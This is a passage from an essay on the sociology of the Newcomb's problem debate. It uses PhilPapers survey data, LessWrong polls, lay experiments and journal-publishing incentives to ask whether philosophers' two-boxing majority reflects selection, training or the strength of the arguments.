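The repair is well motivated, and nobody invented it to save the theory from Egan. Gibbard and Harper's paper already contained a case, Death in Damascus, in which a man must choose between two cities while Death, a reliable predictor, waits in the one he will choose. The more he inclines toward either city, the worse it looks. By 1990, Skyrms had published a general theory of deliberation as a process. The repair relies on the idea that you shouldn't act on beliefs you have reason to revise, which fits naturally with a theory that tells you to act on your beliefs about causes. In these respects, it resembles the way scientists and philosophers normally mend a theory that has served them well.

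The repaired theory implies that shooting is no better than not shooting. Egan and his readers wanted the verdict that she should not shoot, and the theory's defenders ask us to revise our opinion of the case. In the 1970s causal theorists had not allowed Jeffrey to save his formula by asking people to revise their opinion of the smoking gene. Like the repaired theory, Eells's 1984 defence relied on what an agent learns about herself while deliberating, and Sobel had complained that it gave the right advice for the wrong reasons. Such machinery looked like progress when causal theorists used it, though similar machinery had looked like an evasion in the hands of evidentialists.

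Entrenchment would lead us to expect a double standard of that kind, but much of it has an innocent explanation. When the smoking case counted against Jeffrey's theory, philosophers could switch to Stalnaker's formula, which got the case right. In 2007 no available rival handled both the smoker and the would-be assassin, and the simplest general amendment led back to Jeffrey's theory. A philosopher with no loyalty to the causal theory could reasonably have kept it because there was nothing better. Perhaps fewer of those philosophers would have said that the arguments strongly favoured it. Vassend, who prefers the causal theory and offers a new argument for it, describes the debate over counterexamples as a "stalemate", four decades after Lewis called the quarrel about riches a standoff.

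## What surveys of philosophers show about training and selection

The published literature on Newcomb's problem comes from people who cared enough about it to write papers, but surveys also reach philosophers who never have. David Bourget and David Chalmers have run two large surveys through PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical writing. We can use their figures to estimate how many people would have had to change their minds, or stay out of the field, to produce the two-boxing majority among specialists.

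### The two PhilPapers surveys

In 2009 Bourget and Chalmers sent 30 questions to the faculty of 99 departments, most of them leading departments in English-speaking countries, and 931 people replied. One question read, in full, "Newcomb's problem: one box or two boxes?" Respondents could accept or lean toward either answer. *PhilPapers Survey 2020* (2020), the planning document for the second survey, lists ten other possible responses, including accepting both answers, being undecided, and not knowing enough about the problem. PhilPapers' *Preliminary Survey results* groups all of these as "other", a category that includes nearly half of the faculty.

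Undergraduates could also take the survey, though they were outside the target group. In *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*, Carl Shulman, a LessWrong contributor, compared their answers with those of the faculty and the specialists.

| 2009 survey | One box | Two boxes | Other | Two-boxers among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 217 undergraduates | 40 | 35 | 142 | 47% |
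| 931 faculty | 198 | 292 | 441 | 60% |
| 31 specialists | 8 | 19 | 4 | 70% |

The second survey, in 2020, drew on a much wider range of departments, as Bourget and Chalmers (2023) describe in *Philosophers on Philosophy*. They invited 7,685 philosophers, and 1,785 completed the survey. Of those, 714 skipped Newcomb's problem or said they didn't know it well enough. Among the remaining 1,071, 39.0% chose two boxes and 31.2% chose one, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a LessWrong post about the findings, reports that 73% of the 48 specialists in this group chose two boxes and 21% chose one.

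The shares of philosophers who chose two boxes, 31% in 2009 and 39% in 2020, can't be compared directly, because the 2009 percentages include people who skipped the question or didn't know the problem and the 2020 percentages leave them out. With them included, the 2020 figures fall to 23.4% for two boxes and 18.7% for one, though these still describe a different population from the 2009 survey. Fewer than a quarter of the people invited in 2020 took part. Bourget and Chalmers reweighted the answers to correct for an excess of men and of metaphysicians and epistemologists, and two-boxing kept its narrow lead.

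### How much selection, or how much training

Suppose that nobody ever changes their mind about Newcomb's problem, and that the 2009 undergraduates resemble the students from whom the specialists came. There were 19 two-boxing specialists for every 35 two-boxing students, but only 8 one-boxing specialists for every 40 one-boxing students. Two-boxers must then have been about 2.7 times as likely as one-boxers to become specialists:

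(19 ÷ 35) ÷ (8 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.54 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.7

Now suppose instead that both kinds of student were equally likely to specialise, so that all of the difference comes from people changing their minds. One-boxers made up 53.3% of the students who took a side and 29.6% of the specialists who did. About 44% of one-boxers must have switched:

(53.3 − 29.6) ÷ 53.3 ≈ 0.44

That is a net figure. If some two-boxers moved the other way, more one-boxers must have switched to make up for them.

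Neither explanation is far-fetched, and many mixtures of the two would fit equally well. For instance, two-boxers might have been 1.6 times as likely as one-boxers to enter the field, and 29% of the one-boxers who entered might have changed their minds later. The specialists' majority for two boxes could even have arisen without anyone changing their answer, if training gave undecided people their first opinion. Two-thirds of the undergraduates had not taken a side. If a representative group of the undergraduates became specialists, everyone with an opinion kept it, and the undecided who made up their minds favoured two boxes by about six to one, the result would match the 2009 figures.

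All of these estimates depend on the answers of 27 specialists. If we treat them as a random sample, a standard 95% interval for the share of two-boxers among specialists runs from 52% to 84%. If we also allow for chance among the students, the selection factor, estimated at 2.7, could be anywhere from barely above 1 to about 7, and the share who switched, estimated at 44%, could be anywhere from roughly zero to 70%. If three of the 19 two-boxing specialists had answered differently, the estimated selection factor would have been 1.7 and the estimated share who switched would have been 24%.

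Taken alone, the 2009 gap between specialists and other faculty could easily be chance, but the 2020 figures do establish a difference. Among people who took a side in 2020, 22.7% of specialists chose one box, compared with 46.1% of everyone else. This is one of the larger gaps between specialists and other philosophers that Bourget and Chalmers found on any question. If selection alone produced it, two-boxing philosophers would have to be about three times as likely as one-boxing philosophers to specialise in decision theory. If training alone produced it, about half of the one-boxers who specialised would have to switch to two-boxing.

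In the 2009 survey, a good part of the shift towards two-boxing seems to have come before philosophers specialised. If selection explains the shift, two-boxing students were about 1.7 times as likely as one-boxing students to join the faculty, and two-boxing faculty were about 1.6 times as likely as one-boxing faculty to be decision theorists. If those estimates are roughly right, whatever favours two-boxing also affects people who go on to work in other fields, such as ethics or the philosophy of language.

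More respondents would narrow these ranges, but a single survey records only what people think now, so it still couldn't separate selection from training, or persuasion from deference. The only sign of deference it might detect is agreement among people trained in the same place. Views on Newcomb's problem aren't among those that Bourget and Chalmers list as most strongly correlated with the region where respondents took their doctorates, but a region is far too large to reveal a supervisor's influence.

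### The same people eleven years apart

Some faculty answered the survey in both 2009 and 2020, so we can look directly at changes of mind among them. In 2009, 35.0% of this group chose two boxes and 23.1% chose one. In 2020 the figures were 33.5% and 21.7%. If the group had 337 people, which fits the published percentages, each side lost a net five people to the undecided and other responses. Bourget and Chalmers measure swing by how far an answer gains on its rivals, and by that measure there was none.

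The same people did change their minds about other things. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless you divert it onto a track where it will kill one. Opinion within the group shifted 5.9 points towards not diverting it. But most shifts were under two points, which Bourget and Chalmers take as support for the common impression that philosophers seldom change their views.

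Some individuals may have changed their minds about Newcomb's problem between the surveys, because switches in opposite directions would cancel out. But the lack of a net shift is evidence against the idea that a career in philosophy steadily draws faculty towards two-boxing. If training has a large effect, it probably comes in graduate school or before, and the comparison would miss it because these respondents were already on the faculty when it began. The result is also weak evidence against the view that the better arguments gradually win, whichever arguments those are. Ahmed's book defending the evidential theory and the MIRI paper on FDT both came out between the surveys, and neither shifted the totals. The natural reply is that most faculty never read them. Few of the respondents were decision theorists, so we can learn little from the comparison about how studying the subject closely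 affects people's views.

Departments as a whole were nearly as stable as the individuals in them. Bourget and Chalmers compared the original 99 departments with 100 chosen in much the same way, counting the answers as they had in 2009. Two-boxing went from 31.4% to 31.2% and one-boxing from 21.3% to 20.1%, so eleven years of retirements and appointments made almost no difference. Newcomb's problem is also missing from their list of the strongest correlations with year of birth, which suggests no large gap between generations. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* does find signs that specialists in these departments moved further towards two-boxing, but it compares 31 people with 22 and warns that the numbers are small.

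### Two-boxing and analytic philosophy

The surveys covered many other subjects, so they also show what else two-boxers tend to believe. Shulman noticed that in 2009 two-boxers were more likely than one-boxers to be atheists and to hold that the mind is physical. Most theists with an opinion took one box. In the 2020 data, a commenter on *2020 PhilPapers survey results* found 17 groups in which one-boxing was at least as common as two-boxing. They included virtue ethicists, who put character at the centre of morality (112 one-boxers and 100 two-boxers), and communitarians in political philosophy (84 and 67).

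Each of these links might have its own philosophical reason. For example, someone who thinks ethics is mainly about character might naturally ask what kind of person the predictor rewards, as well as what a single act would cause. A simpler possibility is that theism, virtue ethics and communitarianism are all more common among people somewhat outside the mainstream of analytic philosophy, the style of philosophy close to logic and science in which decision theory developed. If so, two-boxing is partly a sign of belonging to that mainstream.

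A breakdown by field gives this idea some support. In the leading departments, *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* found only two fields that favoured one-boxing: ancient Greek and Roman philosophy (41% for one box, 29% for two) and aesthetics (29% and 21%). The post's tentative explanation is that people in such fields have had less exposure to analytic culture and so answer more like the general public. By the same reasoning, specialists in gender, race and sexuality should also have favoured one box, but they preferred two by 54% to 23%. The three groups contained only 17, 14 and 13 people, so all of these results could be flukes.

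A comparison of departments involves many more people. The 470 respondents from the 100 leading departments, which have a higher proportion of analytic philosophers than the rest, favoured two boxes by 43% to 28%. Subtracting them from the total leaves about 600 respondents, who were almost evenly divided, with roughly 36% for two boxes and 34% for one. Most of the two-boxing lead among philosophers therefore comes from the more prestigious and more analytic departments. People there may know the arguments better or have more colleagues who think one-boxing naive.

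Two-boxing is only weakly linked to particular beliefs, and it isn't part of a set of views that analytic philosophers accept or reject as a whole. Its correlation with atheism in 2009 was 0.125, so either view accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the other. None of the strongest correlations between answers that Bourget and Chalmers list for 2020 involves Newcomb's problem.

Decision theorists' opinions on subjects outside their specialty may be more informative about selection. Compared with other philosophers in 2020, they were more favourable to capitalism (a correlation of 0.15), more inclined to think that a person would survive being uploaded to a computer (0.15), and more sympathetic to Hume's view that reasons for action depend on what the agent wants (0.21). The correlation between specialising in decision theory and rejecting one-boxing was slightly smaller, at 0.13. Decision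 theory might well teach people Hume's view, since it takes an agent's preferences as given, but it is hard to see how it would teach them that they could survive uploading. The field evidently attracts people with a certain outlook, and some of them may already favour two-boxing when they enter it.

The same answers are evidence against one explanation of the split between academics and LessWrong, that one-boxers identify with the algorithm they run and two-boxers with their physical bodies. In the leading departments, 67% of decision theorists held that personal identity depends on psychology, compared with 44% of all philosophers there, though only 18 decision theorists answered. They seem more inclined than their colleagues to identify with their algorithms, although they take both boxes.

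### The contrast with LessWrong

In LessWrong's 2012 survey, 726 readers favored one-boxing and 78 favored two-boxing. Another 53 were unsure, 86 didn't understand the problem and 240 gave no answer. Among those who took a side, 90% were one-boxers, a larger majority than two-boxers have had among specialists in any PhilPapers survey.

We can do the same calculation for LessWrong readers, using philosophy undergraduates as a convenient baseline, although most of the site's readers don't come from that group. If selection alone explained the difference between the two groups, one-boxers were about eight times as likely as two-boxers to end up on the site. If changes of mind alone explained it, about 79% of two-boxers switched. The corresponding figures for specialists in 2009 were 2.7 and 44%. If the size of the specialists' majority is a reason to be suspicious of it, there is more reason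 to be suspicious of LessWrong's.

Shulman, who would take one box himself, was willing to consider that, but he first tested a more flattering explanation, that LessWrong readers were hedging. With a 99% accurate predictor, one-boxing is better by $979,000 if the evidential calculation is right, and two-boxing is better by $1,000 if the causal calculation is right. Someone who weights those stakes by her confidence in each theory will take one box if she gives the evidential theory a probability of more than about one in a thousand. Even aLessWrong reader who firmly favored causal theory might therefore take one box. But when Shulman polled readers, most said they were at least 99% confident in one-boxing, which suggests they weren't hedging. He called the poll a weak test, and it was, because someone who takes one box as a hedge can be very confident that doing so is right.

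Shulman also suggested that part of the contrast between philosophers and LessWrong readers might come from training and one-sided exposure. Philosophical training is correlated with two-boxing, and LessWrong readers have less of it on average. Nearly every post about decision theory on the site had argued for one-boxing or assumed it. Shulman thought opinion there might shift if academic decision theorists came to the site to argue for two-boxing, or if the social pressure in favour of one-boxing eased. He also guessed that new graduate students who read the relevant computer science would move towards one-boxing, but he doubted that they would come close to LessWrong's nine-to-one majority for it.

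### Is a specialist majority evidence?

Shulman felt some pressure to reconsider his own view because the experts disagreed with him. The case for deferring to them is that specialists have spent years on the problem, know the objections to each answer, and are more likely than the rest of us to notice a bad argument. We accept this about engineers and doctors without checking their work.

Many slightly reliable opinions can add up to strong evidence if they are independent. Suppose each specialist has a 55% chance of being right about Newcomb's problem and forms an opinion independently. In 2020 the specialists split roughly 35 to 10 in favour of two-boxing, and that margin of 25 would multiply the odds that two-boxing is right by (0.55 ÷ 0.45)²⁵, or about 150. If the 45 specialists instead fell into nine groups of five, each of which took its opinion from a single teacher or book, there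 would be only nine independent opinions, split seven to two, and the factor would be (0.55 ÷ 0.45)⁵, or less than three. We can't tell from the published survey which case is closer to the truth.

Selection can further reduce the value of a majority as evidence. The largest gaps between specialists and other philosophers in 2020 were in the philosophy of religion, where 78% of specialists were theists, compared with 17% of non-specialists. Few atheists treat that figure as a strong reason to believe in God, because they assume that believers are more drawn to the subject. If two-boxers are likewise more drawn to decision theory, their majority among specialists shows only who chose the field. But if clear thinkers are especially likely both to take two boxes and to become decision theorists, the majority is good evidence for two-boxing, even if nobody learned anything by joining the field.

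Bourget and Chalmers say there is perhaps a case for giving specialists' opinions special weight if specialising shapes people's views rather than the reverse. They add that they can't tell from their data which way the influence runs, or whether specialist opinion tends to be true. Even if specialising does shape people's views, that may not justify the extra weight, since a field could teach its members a mistake.

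Elga (2020), in *Newcomb University*, turned that worry into a short play. Professor Causey, a causal decision theorist, shows a potential donor named Neutra around his laboratory, and keeps putting his finger into electrical outlets and getting shocked. He explains that each outlet scans the brain of anyone who approaches and predicts what that person will do:

| | Outlet predicted a touch | Outlet predicted no touch |
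|---|---|---|
| Touch the outlet | An ordinary shock | A pleasant melody |
| Don't touch it | A worse shock | Nothing |

Touching the outlet is better in both columns of the payoff table, so Causey touches it. The scanners are so accurate that nobody has ever heard the melody or received the worse shock. Neutra observes that only the experts in avoiding shocks get shocked. Cats that wander in learn to leave the outlets alone. First-year students know how the outlets work and also leave them alone, because they haven't yet taken Causey's advanced course.

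We normally judge experts by how things turn out for the people who follow their advice. We would stop calling a plumber an expert if his own house was always flooded. But using that test on Causey would mean taking a side in the dispute over causal decision theory, because a causal theorist can defend him as Lewis defended two-boxers who end up poor. The scanner had already marked Causey as a toucher, so he could get only an ordinary shock or a worse one, and he chose the milder.

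The evidential theorist fares no better. In the next scene, Professor Evidentia prepares to give Neutra a painful shock with a stun gun, for Neutra's own good. The week before, a device predicted whether Evidentia would do this. If it predicted that she wouldn't, it gave Neutra twenty shocks then. Evidentia doesn't know what happened. She believes that if she fires, Neutra will almost certainly have had one shock in all, and if she doesn't, twenty. Neutra remembers the previous week and offers to tell her about it. Evidentia puts her fingers in her ears, because if she knew what had happened, she would see no point in the shock and would refuse to give it, and the device would have predicted that.

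Neutra concludes that both professors, Causey and Evidentia, are irrational. The professors answer that their decisions differ only in scenery, so anyone who condemns one decision must approve of the other. They add that a substantial fraction of decision theorists would defend Causey, another would defend Evidentia, and almost none would agree with Neutra. Elga sides with the professors on this point and suspects that the scenery misleads our intuitions in at least one of the cases. He thinks a full defence of either theory must also explain why the opposite answer is so tempting.

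Neutra has missed that the two cases have the same structure. Specialists know this, and she could learn it from them without taking their word for it, by comparing the tables. Decision theorists have earned our trust on questions about what follows from what, and they agree on them whichever theory they hold. But knowing that she can't condemn both professors doesn't tell her which one to excuse. The majority view among specialists is about that choice, where their training gives them less of an advantage over her.

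## How people without philosophical training answer

Judging whether training turns one-boxers into two-boxers requires knowing how people answer without it. The undergraduates in the 2009 PhilPapers survey split almost evenly, but they had already chosen to study philosophy, and some had probably met the problem in class. Polls and experiments with the general public give a better idea of how untrained people answer. Most have found more one-boxers than two-boxers, though the size of the majority varies widely, and one experiment found a clear majority for two boxes.

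### Early polls and experiments

Greene, Latham and colleagues (2024) report in *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* that 652 *Scientific American* readers wrote in and 483 of them (74%) favoured one box. One-boxers had a similar lead in the first 148 letters. Greene and colleagues describe all the other readers as two-boxers, which may be too simple, since some of those first letters took neither side. The readers had also just seen an argument for each answer, so their letters show which argument they preferred rather than what they would have thought unprompted.

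In 2016, 31,854 *Guardian* readers voted on the problem, and 53.5% chose one box. With so many votes, chance could shift the result by only about half a percentage point. But the voters may not have been typical, because people who like puzzles are more likely to vote. Nobody checked whether they had understood this one, either. The two self-selected audiences, both reading for pleasure, differed by 20 points. Unless opinion changed a lot in four decades, or the publications' different ways of telling the story caused the gap, at least one of these audiences is a poor guide to the public.

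Experimenters can control who answers and what they read. According to Greene and colleagues, MacCrimmon and Larsson ran the first controlled study in 1979, and 17 of their 19 participants took one box. With a sample that small, the true share could be anywhere from two-thirds to nearly everyone. It was also unclear whether the participants realised that their choice did not affect the prediction. Some may have imagined backward causation, in which a later event causes an earlier one. If their choice could cause the box to have been filled, taking one box would also be the right choice under causal decision theory, so these answers may not conflict with it.

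In *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky tried to remove that possibility by making the predictor a fictitious computer program that worked from a database compiled beforehand. Of 40 participants, 26 (65%) still took one box. With a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from half to nearly four in five.

### Quasi-magical thinking

Shafir and Tversky connected this result with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both do better if neither betrays than if both do. In their experiments, players cooperated more often when they didn't know what their opponent had done than when they knew. Shafir and Tversky thought that people in this position fail to work through each possibility. A one-boxer might agree that she would take both boxes if she could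 see the million, and also if she could see that it was missing, yet she takes only one when she can't see.

To explain why, they proposed "quasi-magical thinking", which economists have since built into formal models. People who think this way act as though they could influence something already settled, but would deny that they could if asked. George Quattrone and Tversky had found such behaviour in 1984. Participants in a medical test chose actions that pointed to a favourable diagnosis, such as a strong heart, although those actions couldn't affect their health.

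The medical experiment is better evidence for quasi-magical thinking than the Newcomb experiment. Hardly anyone defends trying to improve a diagnosis by manipulating the symptom. But followers of EDT and FDT take one box for reasons that involve no magic, and a participant could have had similar reasons without having heard of either theory. Shafir and Tversky held that there are no grounds for one-boxing without backward causation. Anyone who assumes this will classify every one-boxer as confused, whatever their reasons.

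Dilip Ninan, a philosopher whose argument Greene and colleagues discuss, offers a more charitable explanation. He thinks anyone facing the problem should allow at least a small probability that the choice affects the money. As in Shulman's calculation about hedging between theories, if that probability is above one in a thousand, even a causal decision theorist should take one box. Experimenters would therefore have to make participants almost certain that there was no backward causation before one-boxing could count as a rejection of the causal theory, and one sentence about a database is unlikely to do that.

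When no predictor is involved, ordinary people often reason as causal decision theory recommends. In *Decision makers conceive of their choices as interventions*, Hagmayer and Sloman report four experiments on how people use causal information when they choose. The first two showed that participants based their choices on the causal structure behind a scenario. Hagmayer and Sloman explain that we treat our own choice as an intervention, which comes from outside the system and breaks the link between an action and its usual causes. If you decide to carry an umbrella because a friend asked you to, you don't conclude that it is going to rain. Students evidently don't need a course in decision theory to reason this way, though Quattrone and Tversky's participants show that people don't always do so.

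### A majority for each answer

Greene and colleagues ran two studies that used larger samples than the earlier experiments, did not mention the arguments, and tested comprehension. They expected most participants in each study to one-box. Their story replaced the boxes with a game show. The host offers you $1,000, which you can take or refuse. Before the show, a machine predicted what you would do, and if it predicted that you would refuse, $1,000,000 went into your bank account. The machine has made two million predictions without a mistake, and you can't check your balance. Refusing the $1,000 corresponds to one-boxing, and taking it corresponds to two-boxing.

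One study recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk and the other through Prolific, both websites where people answer questionnaires for small payments.

| | Mechanical Turk study | Prolific study |
|---|---|---|
| People recruited | 343 | 320 |
| People who passed all the checks | 99 | 92 |
| Does the story mention that the machine works from information collected before the show? | No | Yes |
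| Questions about the payoffs | 2 | 4 |
| Refused the thousand (one-boxing) | 84 (84.8%) | 31 (33.7%) |
| Took the thousand (two-boxing) | 15 (15.2%) | 61 (66.3%) |

The 51-point gap is far too large to be chance, but its cause is uncertain because the story, the questions and the website all changed at once. Greene and colleagues think the questions mattered most. Shafir and Tversky had already told participants how their predictor worked, and most participants still took one box.

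In the Mechanical Turk study, both questions were about cases in which the machine was right, and comparing only those two outcomes makes refusing the thousand look obviously better. The Prolific study also asked about the cases in which the machine was wrong, so by the end participants had worked out the whole payoff table, in which taking the thousand always adds a thousand.

Greene and colleagues suggest that people use a tacit rule of thumb, that two things that nearly always go together must be causally connected, and so treat the money as depending on their choice. Thinking about the machine's possible mistakes stops them from doing this, because it reminds them that the money is already in the account or isn't. If they are right, the usual one-boxing majority among the public is largely a product of how experimenters have described the problem, and is no evidence that most people are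 natural evidentialists.

The size of the gap between specialists and the public also depends on which sample represents the public. Among specialists who took a side in the 2020 survey, 22.7% chose one box. If training alone explains the gap, about 73% of one-boxers must switch based on the Mechanical Turk figures, but only about 33% based on the Prolific figures. If selection alone explains it, two-boxers must be more likely than one-boxers to become specialists, by a factor of about 19 based on the Mechanical Turk figures and about 1.7 based on the Prolific figures. The 11-point difference between the Prolific participants and the specialists is small enough to be due to chance.

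Answering four short questions may raise the share of untrained people who choose both boxes most of the way to the share among specialists. Specialists know the payoff table by heart, and perhaps most people who fully understand it will choose both boxes, even with no supervisor to please and no career at stake. The responses to these questions are the strongest evidence from the public for the comprehension explanation.

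### Did the questions improve understanding?

Both studies excluded about 71% of the people they recruited for failing attention checks, not following instructions or getting a comprehension question wrong, so the results describe only the minority who got everything right. Some of the comprehension questions concerned an unrelated story in the same questionnaire. Four questions exclude more confused people than two, so some of the shift could have come from removing one-boxers who had misread the story, without changing anyone's mind. Prolific's participants may also differ from Mechanical Turk's. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to recruit everyone from one website and assign the two sets of questions at random.

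The manuscript's list of four questions also repeats the one about participants taking the money when the machine expected them to refuse it, and omits the one about taking it when the machine expected them to take it. This is probably a slip in the write-up, since Greene and colleagues say the questions covered all four outcomes. If participants did see the questions as printed, they worked out the best possible result of two-boxing twice and never worked out its usual result.

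A more basic difficulty is that the questions covered only how much money you would have in each case, not causation. A participant who believed in backward causation could have answered them all correctly, and so could a convinced evidentialist. The 31 people in the Prolific study who refused the thousand understood the payoffs as well as the 61 who took it.

Greene and colleagues also asked participants to imagine waking after a night out, briefly unable to remember what they had done on the show. Participants then said whether they would rather get the news that they had taken the thousand or that they had refused it. A causal decision theorist should hope to learn that she refused, because she would then almost certainly be a millionaire. The contrast between good news and good effects is important in Joyce's defence of two-boxing, and he uses it to explain why people feel torn over the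 problem.

Of the 61 Prolific participants who took the thousand, 56 also preferred to learn that they had taken it, so hardly any answered as Joyce would. Nine of the 15 two-boxers in the Mechanical Turk study said the same. Greene and colleagues conclude that untrained two-boxers generally don't distinguish between what they would choose and what they would like to learn, so this distinction can't explain why they take both boxes.

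The result also casts some doubt on the idea that the extra questions gave participants a better grasp of the problem. Someone who understood that the money didn't depend on her choice, but also trusted the machine's record, would still see that refusing the thousand was better news. Someone who ignored the record would think that taking the thousand was both the better act and the better news, which is how most of the two-boxers answered. Half of the questions in the Prolific study concerned mistakes that the machine had never made in two million attempts, and these questions may have led people to treat such mistakes as real possibilities. If so, they introduced a new misunderstanding while correcting an earlier one. Some participants may also have wanted to learn that they had acted sensibly, regardless of what that implied about how much money they had.

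Greene and colleagues also tested whether two-boxing is linked to future bias. Many people are future-biased, which means they prefer pain to be behind them and pleasure to be ahead. Two-boxers insist that the contents of the box are already settled, so they might care less about the past in general. The studies tested for future bias with a story about a pill that causes pain or pleasure, in which you can't remember whether you have taken it yet. In the Mechanical Turk study, about 40% of two-boxers and 36% of one-boxers were future-biased. In the Prolific study, the figures were 38% and 42%, so there was no sign of a connection. If some temperament draws two-boxers into decision theory, it probably isn't future bias.

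In *Discrepancies Between Normative and Descriptive Models of Decision Making*, the psychologists Stanovich and West (1999) tested the understanding/acceptance principle, the idea that the better people understand a principle of good reasoning, the more they tend to follow it. They looked at whether more reflective and able people were more likely to give the standard answers to various reasoning problems, and they also gave participants arguments for and against those answers. Researchers could apply the same method to Newcomb's problem to find out which way people move after hearing both sides.

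The *Scientific American* letters are a crude substitute for that experiment. The readers who wrote them had seen the argument for two boxes, and most weren't persuaded. Philosophers who don't specialise in decision theory also make the comprehension explanation harder to accept. Many of them presumably know the payoff table, yet 46% of those who took a side in 2020 chose one box. Even if people clearly moved towards two boxes, that might not settle who is right. Hardman (2001), in *The understanding/acceptance principle: I understand it, but don't accept it*, doubted that the principle can help us decide between rival theories of rationality, and saw little evidence that anyone had applied it successfully.

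Another limit of all these studies is that the million and the thousand dollars were imaginary. Participants earned $1 or $1.50 for their time and lost nothing by refusing the thousand. Some might have answered differently if the money had been real, and others may have said what they would like to think they would do. The choices alone also don't show why people made them.

### Students who reason from commitment

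Wolfgang Schwarz's *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* describes an undergraduate class in which opinion divided as usual, but few of the one-boxers were evidential decision theorists. They argued that committing yourself to one box would make it likely that the predictor puts a million in it. After some discussion, many of them agreed that their reasoning would also favour taking one box if both boxes were transparent.

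In the transparent version you can see whether the million is there, so leaving the thousand behind tells you nothing new about the other box, and EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both. Students who would still take only one box can't be following EDT. Quasi-magical thinking doesn't explain their choice well either, because Shafir and Tversky's explanation depended on the chooser not knowing what had already happened. The extra questions in the Prolific study probably wouldn't change these students' minds, since they would leave a thousand dollars behind while looking at the million.

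Schwarz is recalling one class, without numbers, and he is not neutral, since he thinks nobody can rationally decide to take one box. Students who have defended an answer in front of their classmates may also accept a strange consequence to avoid backing down. Schwarz adds that he hadn't noticed this pattern in earlier years, perhaps because he hadn't asked. But the students had no obvious reason to invent an argument that their teacher rejected, and the same argument has respectable defenders.

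Schwarz takes the students' argument seriously. He says it is uncontroversial that, if you know about the problem before the predictor makes its prediction, you should commit yourself to taking one box if you can. By commitment he means what Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne call *binding*, which makes your future self carry out the plan automatically, without deciding anything when the boxes arrive. In the standard problem you learn about the predictor too late to bind yourself, so the students' argument works only if you should have bound yourself earlier, in case such a predictor ever came along. Spohn has endorsed that policy, and Schwarz sees FDT as a relative of it.

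Schwarz argues against this with a case called Newcomb's Revenge. A demon works out what you would do in the original problem and leaves the million only if you would take *both* boxes there. Everyone who meets this demon should take both boxes in front of them, which gives $1,000 to those whose policy is to one-box in the original problem and $1,001,000 to those whose policy is to two-box. Schwarz thinks the two stories are equally far-fetched, so we can't say which policy pays better without knowing more about the world.

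A reader of Schwarz's blog argued that people constantly judge our character to decide whether to trust us, and reward those who wouldn't take advantage of them, whereas vengeful demons are rare. Schwarz answered that real people already care about integrity, their reputation and each other, so fewer everyday situations have the structure of Newcomb's problem than the money alone would suggest. Either way, the students who one-box may be applying to an imaginary predictor a habit that serves them well with friends and employers, rather than believing in magic or misunderstanding the payoffs.

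To persuade students who favor taking one box to take both, a teacher has to convince them that a policy can be worth having even though the act it calls for is irrational when the time comes. Causal theorists think beginners haven't yet learned to make this distinction, while supporters of FDT think the distinction is the mistake that keeps specialists from taking one box.

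## Journals, doctoral training and citations in academic philosophy

Specialising in decision theory usually requires a university post, and universities mostly hire people who publish in journals. If work that builds on causal decision theory is easier to publish than work that proposes a replacement, the theory could keep its lead for decades even without new arguments in its favour. But philosophers are also rewarded with publication for disagreeing with each other, so the same pressures might prolong the dispute instead.

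### The cost of a new theory

The leading philosophy journals accept few of the papers they receive. PJIP (2024), a directory of philosophy journals, collected acceptance rates for 50 journals in 2023. The average was 21.1%, but *The Philosophical Review* accepted 2.2% and *Ethics* 1.5%. The *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* (BJPS) received 607 submissions in 2024 and had an acceptance rate of 10%.

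Some published acceptance rates are misleading. Daily Nous' *Philosophy's Journal Problem Captured in One Number?* (2025) reported that *The Journal of Philosophy* had received 403 papers in the first half of 2025 and accepted one. The site later explained that this left out papers submitted in 2024 and accepted in 2025. The philosopher Brian Weatherson commented that such journals hardly ever accept a paper without asking for revisions, and that *The Journal of Philosophy* seemed to have accepted about 90% of revised papers the year before. It had asked for revisions to nine of the 295 papers it had dealt with, so its real acceptance rate was probably about 3%. APA Journal Surveys' *Journal of Philosophy*, which relies on authors to report their own results, gives a rate of 21.55%, perhaps because authors are more likely to report acceptances.

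Handfield and Zollman, in *Rejection Rates Should Not Be a Measure of Journal Quality*, say that philosophers commonly judge the quality of a journal's papers by its rejection rate when deciding whom to hire or promote. A young philosopher therefore needs several papers in selective journals within a few years.

High rejection rates make a new theory a riskier project than an amendment to a known one. Lee and Schunn (2011), in *Social Biases and Solutions for Procedural Objectivity*, surveyed the editors of general philosophy journals and found an average rejection rate of about 92%. If a paper has an 8% chance at each journal and its author tries five in turn, the chance that one accepts it is 1 − 0.92⁵, or 34%. Suppose also that an amendment takes four months to write and a new theory takes two years (both figures are invented). In two years, an author could write six amendments and have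 a 92% chance of publishing at least one, or write one new theory and have a 34% chance of publishing it. Kevin Richardson, commenting on Handfield and Zollman's argument, observed that when publication is a lottery, people will buy as many tickets as they can.

A new theory is also harder to judge than a counterexample to an existing one. A referee who knows the causal formula can check in an afternoon whether a proposed counterexample works. To assess a new theory, she has to work out what it recommends in all the familiar cases and decide which unwelcome results she can tolerate. Referees are hard to find even for ordinary papers. In 2024 the British Journal for the Philosophy of Science sent out 1,471 invitations to referees, who accepted 598.

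Referees also expect authors to know what others have written. Daily Nous' *The Questions a Referee Should Ask of the Paper They're Reviewing* includes a question about "egregious errors or oversights", and a referee could count neglect of the main literature as an oversight. In decision theory that literature includes Gibbard and Harper, Lewis and Joyce, so even a determined opponent has to begin an attack on the established causal theory with another exposition of it. The requirement is reasonable, since an author who hasn't read Lewis may spend many pages rediscovering the standoff he described.

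### Do referees favour their own side?

So far the incentives only favour papers about causal decision theory, including attempts to refute it. They would favour belief in the theory if referees were harder on work they disagreed with.

Lee and Schunn's survey shows how that could happen. About 40% of the editors who replied said they never or rarely accept a paper that has received one negative review, while 20% said that one positive review keeps them from rejecting a paper. A hostile referee therefore has more power than a friendly one. Among the specialists who answered the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 73% chose two boxes and 21% chose one. If an editor picked two of these specialists at random as referees, a paper defending one-boxing would have a 93% chance of getting at least one two-boxer, while a paper defending two-boxing would have a 38% chance of getting at least one one-boxer.

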